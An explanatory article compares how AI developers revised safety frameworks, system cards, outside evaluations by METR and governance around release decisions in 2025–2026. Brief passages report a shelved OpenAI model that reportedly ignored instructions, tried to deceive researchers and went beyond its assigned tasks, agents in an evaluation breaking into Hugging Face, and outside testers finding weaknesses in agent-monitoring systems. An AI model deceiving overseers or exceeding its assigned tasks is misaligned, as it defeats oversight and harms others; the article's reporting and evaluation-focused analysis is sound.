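| xAI, outside testing | Commits to having outsiders test its safeguards | "may also provide" outside testers with unredacted documents |
| xAI, law enforcement | Will notify "immediately" | "may notify" |
| xAI, thresholds | Specific levels of capability | Removed |
| Google DeepMind, updating the safety argument | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
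| Google DeepMind, AI that speeds up AI research | "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numbers | One threshold with a general definition |
| Google DeepMind, competitors | No provision | Can weigh its added risk against that of competitors |

xAI's missing thresholds look the worst. In July 2025, between the two versions, it released its model Grok 4, which scored above the cyber thresholds in the draft. The August text then left those thresholds out. xAI may have had a good reason, and companies do cut things from drafts. But under the February text an outsider could have asked why a model over the threshold was on sale, and under the August text the question no longer arises.

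Google DeepMind's revision is more mixed. Its framework became less precise, but it was the only one of the twelve to cover all four main risks on SaferAI's list, including harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute also credits the updated framework with adding manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. The changes that Stelling and colleagues tabulate all lowered a score, so a fair picture requires looking for improvements separately.

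Anyone can make such a comparison with a few steps:

1. Save a copy of every version, since a company may take the old one down.
2. Compare the thresholds, the safeguards and the pause commitment first, and leave the introduction for last.
3. Mark each change as stronger, weaker or unclear, and note the company's reason if it gave one.
4. Check the date against the company's recent model releases.

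The footnotes are worth reading too, because a change there can weaken a commitment. In May 2025 Anthropic amended one to narrow the group of attackers its security standard had to stop. The amendment widened an exclusion from highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state to all sophisticated insiders. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. It argued that the main danger at that level came from users getting around the safeguards, which is a far easier way to misuse a model than stealing it. That may well be right, but the amendment still reduced what the company had promised.

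### Anthropic's version 3

The best-known revision took effect on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced its whole policy with version 3. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the company's most significant update yet. Version 3 dropped the original 2023 policy's commitment, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety measures couldn't keep up.

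The old promise was less firm than many people remember. Version 2.2 already contained the competitor clause, and Stelling and colleagues gave its pause commitment only 50%. But pausing was the default, and Anthropic would have had to invoke an exception to avoid it.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay its own work in two situations, both involving a model capable enough to cross the threshold for automated AI research:

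- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

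These promises don't cover the case where a careless competitor has an equally capable model. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so. Even the second promise may rarely apply, because Anthropic would need strong evidence about every rival's safeguards, and it admits it often won't have enough information.

The new version also added some useful requirements. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that it uses only internally. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must explain the comparison and what it did to push for regulation. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself, though these are not firm commitments. Overall, the new version requires Anthropic to explain more to the public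 but restrains it less than the previous version did.

#### The threshold that Anthropic has since met

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the filing was about the company's research as a whole and the earlier statement was about a single model.

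In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to have the matching safeguards ready or pause when a threshold was crossed, unless it used its competitor clause. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold leads to a delay only in the two situations above. Anthropic had revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026. The July change clarified that AI progress has to speed up overall, so it isn't enough for AI tools to make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic explained both changes, and its reasoning for the July one is sensible. But a company that keeps adjusting a threshold it is approaching should expect close scrutiny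 of each change.

### OpenAI and Meta

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to read the wording of the pledges as well as the reviewers' verdict.

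An early version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, set up a "dedicated workstream" for finding new kinds of risk. The later version that Stelling and colleagues scored no longer included it. In that version, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the risk level it calls Critical, but also allowed itself to weigh its safeguards against those of competitors. It described in detail the security it would need for High, the level below, but not for Critical.

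On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on September 1. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote that Astra would need stronger safeguards.

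Meanwhile, Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself. The new rules may be better, since the break-in had exposed gaps in the old ones. But rewriting a rule just as the first model comes under it is awkward. A fair check would compare Astra's safeguards with the text in force when OpenAI first saw the evidence, and then with its replacement.

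Meta's record is also mixed. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the companies that retreated on pausing, but credits it with describing risks in more detail and adding provisions on loss of control. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The 2025 wording quoted here is good evidence of how these companies' promises changed, but the newest text is therefore a better starting point for judging them today.

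### Why companies loosened their promises

One of the two main reasons companies give for loosening their promises is that a lone pause could backfire. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others kept going, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relays an executive's blunter remark that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

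This is a serious argument, but its strength depends on how long the pause would last and how close the rivals are. Pausing for a month to fix a known problem is very different from leaving the field. A company could cap its potential losses by promising a pause with a time limit. Anthropic also conceded in the policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so the promise had not yet caused it to lose the lead when it gave the promise up.

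The other reason is that companies set their early rules badly, and there are convincing examples. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round three days late and extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had led to rushed tests. It also decided that an early threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, had been too low to justify the safeguards attached to it.

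One way to test this explanation is to check whether the corrections loosen the rules, tighten them, or do both. If the early rules were inaccurate, some should turn out too lax and others too strict. Anthropic's 2024 revision did both, since it also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Corrections that all loosen the rules would be more suspicious, though not conclusive, because a company that started out very cautious would mostly need to loosen its rules.

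#### What critics reply

Critics' main objection to competitor clauses is that they can lower everyone's standards together. Suppose five companies each have a model that could help an attacker build a weapon. Each can truthfully say that its own safeguards would make little difference, since the attacker would use one of the other four models. If all five reason this way, none adds safeguards, although together they could have removed the danger. Stelling and colleagues point to a similar problem over time, in which companies measure themselves against their rivals and one company's lower standard becomes a reason for the next to lower its own.

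The Frontier Model Forum has replied that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is true, but it is an argument for an agreement that binds all of them. A competitor clause does nothing to bring about such an agreement unless it also requires the company to seek one. Anthropic's policy does some of this by requiring the company to report on its push for regulation whenever it relies on the comparison with competitors.

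The other objection is about trust. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Anthropic had the right to change the policy, which it had always called a living document, but people have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can withdraw just before it becomes hard to keep.

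The critics have the stronger case on the wording of a competitor clause, which would be easier to defend if it set a minimum that no rival's behavior could lower and required the company to announce publicly when it used the clause. The companies are more persuasive about the underlying problem, which is that no single developer can make the industry safe by stopping.

### When the document and the conduct diverge

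A company that weakens its safety framework doesn't always become less careful in practice. On October 6, 2026, about seven months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic completed a Roadmap goal almost three months early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system to find jailbreaks and compared it with the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic set the goal and judged whether it had met it, but the work is more substantial than a change of wording.

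On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic chose to hold back in November, but its own policy has required much less restraint since February. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so this one is good evidence that Anthropic is being careful now but weaker evidence that it will be next year.

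A company with a strong framework can also fail to follow it. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a system card. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, though OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report is right, OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and a reader comparing versions of its framework would have seen no change.

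Companies describe some of their better practices outside their frameworks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a web post from November 2026, describes keeping models in sealed test environments and watching them closely when employees use them. Both are sensible responses to the July break-in. But a web post has no version number or list of changes, so outsiders would find it harder to notice if OpenAI stopped doing these things. Such practices would be better placed in the framework, where comparing versions would reveal a later deletion.

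## Checking what was tested and disclosed before a release

A safety framework covers all of a company's models, so it can't show how carefully the company tested any one of them. Readers can check the model's system card for that, and they will learn more by looking for answers to a few specific questions than by starting at the first page.

### Six questions for a system card

1. Which dangers did the company test for? If its framework names a danger and the card leaves it out, the company should explain why.
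2. How hard did the testers try to draw out each dangerous ability?
3. Did the company test people with and without the model's help?
4. Who outside the company tested the model?
5. What were the terms? These include who paid, how long the testers had, what they could see and whether the company could change or block what they wrote.
6. Did the testing finish before employees began using the model widely?

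Researchers call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation". It matters because a model can score badly for reasons that wouldn't stop an attacker. If a model refuses to discuss pathogens and the tester counts each refusal as a failure, the model will appear to know very little. Careful developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version as well, which lacks the training to refuse. They also add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and work through a task in steps. A low score is weak evidence of safety if the developer doesn't describe this work.

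Even with good elicitation, these tests measure the model alone, while a human uplift trial measures how much the model helps a person. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other only the internet. Suppose that 8 of 20 people succeed with the model and 4 of 20 without it. The success rate doubles from 20% to 40%, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +48 percentage points. The model might have made no difference or a large one, so a card that reports a trial should give the group sizes.

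Timing matters because a model can do harm before its public release, as METR argued in January 2025. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own evaluations. The most useful date for a card to include is the day most employees gained access to the model, which readers could compare with the dates of the tests.

### Anthropic and xAI compared

Anthropic has the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, and xAI has one of the three failing grades. The table applies the six questions to what the two companies had disclosed by that summer. It also includes METR's later work for Anthropic.

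| Question | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers tested | Strong tests of automated AI research and of scheming (a model hiding its aims from people) | "Gaping holes", with no data on automated AI research |
| Elicitation | Strong | Weak |
| Human uplift trial | None for its flagship model | None for its flagship model |
| Outside testers | METR tested at least three models before release in 2026, but there was no independent audit | Did not answer the institute's survey, which asks about this |
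| Terms | METR worked unpaid on Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could edit its summary | Did not answer |
| Timing | Did not disclose how outside tests related to internal use | Did not disclose this either |

The companies differ most on the tests they ran themselves, and they are equally bad on uplift trials. xAI's missing survey answers don't prove that it had no outside testers, but it returned the survey in earlier years, so it evidently could have answered.

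Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the company reviews a model before internal deployment. Anthropic's own staff conduct that review, so the section answers only part of the last question.

### What reviewers found across the industry

Other companies have the same gap in uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that none of the nine developers had run one on its flagship model in the index, and one reviewer called this "a big threat vector". Companies may have run trials on other models, but a result from an older model is a poor guide to a newer one with more knowledge.

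Hardly any developer had obtained an independent review of its safety tests, either. In such a review, outsiders check the company's own methods and conclusions instead of running their own tests. The reviewers noted that Google DeepMind had "no formal audit" and that Anthropic had a "minimal external footprint". One also complained that the companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they picked them. A company could answer all six questions well for biological weapons and still miss a different harm that its model goes on to cause.

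The institute found that some developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, offered to pay their outside testers. Other companies disclosed little about how independent their testers were or whether those testers could publish freely. Payment creates a conflict of interest, since a tester who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. But testing takes skilled people a lot of time, and someone has to pay for it. The right to publish probably matters more, because a paid tester who can publish anything is more useful to the public than a volunteer whose report the company can block.

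OpenAI told the institute that its external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Employees were already relying on the model, and it was already working inside the company's systems, while outsiders were still looking for problems. OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting this, because no other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use. The others may have done the same or worse. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, so its findings depend on such disclosures being true.

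### What "tested by METR" can mean

METR is probably the best-known outside tester, and its work on Anthropic's models in 2026 shows how much tests can vary in depth. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though developers give it access to models and free use of them.

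Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's own hardest software tasks to try to set a quick upper limit on what it could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find a limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic.

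METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1, in the model's September system card, relied even more on the company. METR (2026) worked mainly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. This may well have been a sensible use of ten days, since Anthropic had far more data than METR could have collected, but METR would have had little chance of noticing if Anthropic's figures were wrong.

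The terms changed a good deal over the autumn:

| Work by METR | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Anthropic's figures and a few tests of METR's own | Could edit it, but METR approved the final version |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could redact it or veto publication |
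| Assessment of research speed, November | About 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information |

A company with the right to veto a review may not use that right. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. They could report this only because Anthropic let them publish. If a company vetoes a review altogether, outsiders may never learn that it existed.

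#### Catching errors in a company's argument

METR's work was most clearly useful when it reviewed Anthropic's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the survey too small and its answer options too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

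METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because by then its own tests and other evidence suggested that the model couldn't do the work. It added that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. So Anthropic had reached the right answer with a bad argument, and the same argument might give the wrong answer for a stronger model.

Outsiders can also test a company's internal defenses. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, two people, one of them from METR, did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. The companies' own staff had presumably been looking for weaknesses too, so these findings are a good reason to invite more outside testers.

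### METR's November reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) went much deeper. It assessed whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because progress at twice the earlier pace can trigger the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's framework.

Anthropic gave METR data on several stages of training, the computing power each used, benchmark scores for unreleased models and its forecasts for a future one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time staff and some 15 interviews. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither asked to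 try the unreleased models nor got to, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the published support comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

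#### The wording in the August risk report

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It expressed less certainty in the private version, which METR read. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was slightly below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

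The otherwise trivial gap between 1.97 and 2 mattered because the threshold was 2, and the public wording understated how close Anthropic was to it. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it should have included the uncertainty. Trade secrecy doesn't seem to explain the omission, since the private sentence became public three months later without any obvious benefit to a rival.

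#### The redactions

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

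Disclosing the redactions is much better than cutting material silently, but readers still can't fully check METR's estimate. The public evidence is consistent with either a modest speedup or a near tripling, and METR's reasons for settling on a doubling are partly redacted. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

A company publishes a system card only when it releases a model, so a reader who relies on system cards will miss developments in the company's most advanced models between releases. The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could make that argument.

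### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

METR looked at one company in great depth. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is broader but less detailed. It scores 13 developers on how much each discloses about its flagship foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can build on. Of the 100 yes-or-no indicators, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it afterwards.

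Companies could submit a report on their own practices. For six that didn't, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, compared with 75.6% for the White House pledges. Each company could respond to its draft score, and these responses raised the average by almost ten points. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into answering.

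The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, which the abstract gives as 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

The index rewards disclosure, much of it unrelated to danger, so IBM's score doesn't mean that it tested its model most carefully. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each passed at most three of the 34 items on data, computing power and other inputs, which lowered their totals. Wan and colleagues found that most companies publish test results but give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization.

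#### How much of the fall is real

Part of the fall comes from a change in the companies. Nine of the 13 had also been in the 2024 index, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged 30, and Meta's own score was also about 30, so the other two had roughly 60 points between them. Leaving out all four newcomers, the 2025 average is

(13 × 40.7 − 14 − 14 − 60) ÷ 9 ≈ 49.

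The newcomers thus account for about 8 of the 17 points, nearly half the fall. Five companies also left after 2024, which may explain some of the rest.

But scores also fell at companies that stayed. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Mistral and Anthropic had submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which could have lowered their scores even if their practices hadn't changed. The other four submitted reports in both years and still lost 13 points on average, so neither the mix of companies nor missing reports can explain their decline.

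The indicators changed a lot. Only nine stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from older ones and 55 were new. Several became stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in very general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier, such as those that now require a company to disclose only its five largest sources of data.

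A harder test probably doesn't explain why Meta lost 29 points while Amazon lost 2, since it would tend to lower everyone's score. IBM gained at least ten points on the new list, scoring 95 when the top score in 2024 was 85. There is also some direct evidence that disclosure has declined, as AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

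At least some companies became more secretive, but the drop from 58 to 40 greatly exaggerates how much the industry as a whole changed. The totals can't show how much of the remaining nine points or so came from stricter questions and how much from companies disclosing less. Scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would be a good way to find out. Anyone using a later edition should first check whether the questions or the set of companies changed again.

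The drop in participation is easier to interpret. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted a report (74%), and in 2025 only 7 of 23 did (30%). The longer contact list doesn't explain the drop, since 7 out of 19 would still have been only 37%. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that this kind of transparency doesn't suit a business that sells to other businesses, which is a weak excuse because the top three scorers also sell to other businesses.

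### Why open weights don't guarantee disclosure

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and study the model, but these developers vary widely in how much else they disclose. Five of the 13 developers in the index had flagship models with open weights. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while the other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, which is below the average for the whole index.

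Someone who downloads a model's weights can't tell from them what data the developer used, which dangers it tested for, what it found or why it decided to release the model. Wan and colleagues therefore count open weights as just one of the 100 indicators.

A big advantage of open weights is that outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission. Researchers can run their own elicitation and publish whatever they find. But they can start only after the release, when other people have the weights too and the developer can't take them back. Testing before release therefore matters even more for these models, and it requires the developer's cooperation. OpenAI sought outside review before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight model from 2025. METR reviewed the methods of OpenAI's risk experiments, made recommendations and published a summary of how OpenAI followed them up.

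### When secrecy is justified

Security is one of the two main reasons companies withhold detail. A full account of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and a list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. Giving outsiders private access also carries risks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

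The other reason is commercial. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he defended them, Brinsa reports, as a way to protect trade secrets and keep rivals from learning how to speed up their own work. There is also a safety argument for the redactions, because revealing how to speed up AI research would help the least careful companies move faster. That argument is also very convenient for a company that was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary.

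Both are good reasons to hide the contents of a test or a research method, but they do little to justify leaving the answers to the six questions out of a system card. A company can name its outside testers, the terms they worked under and the dates of the tests without helping an attacker or a rival. It can also report how many people took part in an uplift trial and what difference the model made, while keeping the task private.

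METR's arrangement in November is the best so far for details that do need protection. Outsiders see the private evidence, publish their own conclusions and mark what is missing. But everything depends on one evaluator, which the company invited. Mowshowitz would like Congress to demand the full report. Giving a second evaluator the same access, and having it reach its conclusions separately, would be less drastic and wouldn't require Anthropic to publish more data. If the two disagreed, readers would learn how much of the estimate came from METR's judgment.

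## Checking who can stop a release and whether anyone has

An outside evaluator can warn a developer that a model is dangerous, but someone inside the company has to act on the warning. It therefore helps to know who has the authority to hold a model back, and whether anyone has used that authority when doing so was expensive.

### Who decides, objects and audits

A company's safety framework is the natural place to check who can stop a release. A good one names the person who makes the final decision on a release, the people who can object, and the auditors who check that the safeguards work. It also tells employees where to report a problem.

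Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on this kind of governance. The median score was 20%, against a peer ceiling of 75%, the largest gap in their study. This gap may also be the easiest to close, because companies can copy the committees and audit rules used by banks or nuclear operators.

Most of the frameworks did not describe a dedicated risk officer, meaning a senior executive who is responsible for risk and not for sales, so the median score for this was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for documenting such a role in detail, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something close to it.

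Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit. Internal auditors check safeguards that other employees run, and ideally report to the board instead of to the executives whose work they check. All six signers of the September White House accord are among the twelve companies, so at least one signer had scored zero. The accord's second point now calls for an internal team that does much the same job.

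A company may have auditors that it doesn't mention in its framework, but when a post is documented, outsiders can ask who holds it and notice if it falls vacant. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who has the final decision or a veto, which matters because a safety team without a veto may be unable to stop a release it objects to.

### Boards and committees at three developers

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No other developer got more than a D+. These top three companies have quite different governance arrangements.

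Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors and are designed to choose a majority over time. This gives outsiders real influence, but it works slowly, because the trustees act through the directors, who can replace the chief executive, who can stop a release. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the chief executive and the risk officer made the final decision and then informed the board and the trust. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. That provision is worth rechecking now that the company has sold shares to the public.

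At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangers and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders can overrule it, and the Future of Life Institute wants them to lose that power. Letting them keep it is defensible, since the group could be wrong and someone has to answer for the final decision. But leaders who overrule their safety advisers should at least have to tell people outside management. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release.

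That board's independence is in doubt, though. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical page from a watchdog campaign, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, of whom only two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation ever had to overrule the company, the other nine would be overruling a board on which they also sit. Serving on both boards probably helps directors understand the company better, but that does not make up for a lack of independence from it.

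Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined in September 2026. OpenAI had agreed with California's attorney general to add a director with that background within a year, and did so about six weeks early. The campaigners call the appointment the bare minimum and suspect it was made for publicity, because it came soon after the Hugging Face break-in. Both criticisms may be right, but the agreement produced a director outsiders can name, which is more than most voluntary promises have done.

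Google DeepMind's framework is the vaguest of the three on this point. It leaves decisions to "appropriate" governance bodies without naming them. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body, if any, could stop a deployment independently of the company's executives.

Governments can stop a release too. In June 2026, days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, reports that the interruption lasted twenty days. A company deserves no credit for a stop the government imposed, so such cases should be kept separate from voluntary ones.

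### Whether employees can report problems safely

Employees often know about a danger before the board does. A whistleblowing policy should explain what they can report, to whom, and how the company will protect them. Only two of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index publish theirs. Publishing the policy lets employees read it, or show it to a lawyer, without alerting a manager.

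A company can have a decent policy and still treat people badly, so anyone judging it should look for disputes with former staff as well as read the policy. The institute found the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but thought Meta had undermined it by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticizing the company. OpenAI used to have such agreements too. In 2024, after a public outcry, it released former employees from terms that had threatened their shares in the company if they criticized it.

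The absence of disputes is harder to interpret. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel and no reported incidents at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Their employees may have no concerns or no safe way to raise them.

California's SB 53 makes this a little less dependent on goodwill. It bars developers from retaliating against employees who handle severe risks if they report a serious danger, and it requires larger developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel. But it protects other staff less, even though an engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice a problem.

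### What companies have actually held back

A delay or refusal is easier to judge if you know what the company gave up, how long it lasted, whether a written rule required it, and who outside the company can confirm it. The written rule matters because a company that stops only by choice may not stop next time.

| Action in 2026 | Cost | Length | Written rule | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
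| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | An upgrade to a flagship model that was weeks old | Permanent for this model | An internal standard | Anyone can see that it did not come out, but the reason is harder to check |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | A later start for the next generation | At least six weeks | None cited | Evaluators working inside Anthropic |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Later product launches | Until its misuse filters improve | An internal standard | Anyone can see the pause, and evaluators could check the filters |
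| Anthropic waits before using new models in research | Some research speed | 14 days for each frontier model | The announcement itself, as an experiment | Evaluators working inside Anthropic |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | A contract | The contract was forfeited | Its limits on weapons and surveillance | The Pentagon |

#### The OpenAI model that never came out

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its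 assigned tasks.

This is a good example of a test affecting a release. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, which is valuable to customers but also makes deception more dangerous.

The commercial cost was probably modest. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before, so it had other new models to sell. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter at the time, a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited at most two months for an upgrade. It's also unclear whether the safety staff could have blocked the model if OpenAI's leaders had wanted to release it.

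#### Anthropic's delayed training run

News reports of Anthropic's November 30 announcement often conflated several measures. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic moved the planned start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers can still use all of Anthropic's current models.

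Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. It was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Anthropic might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

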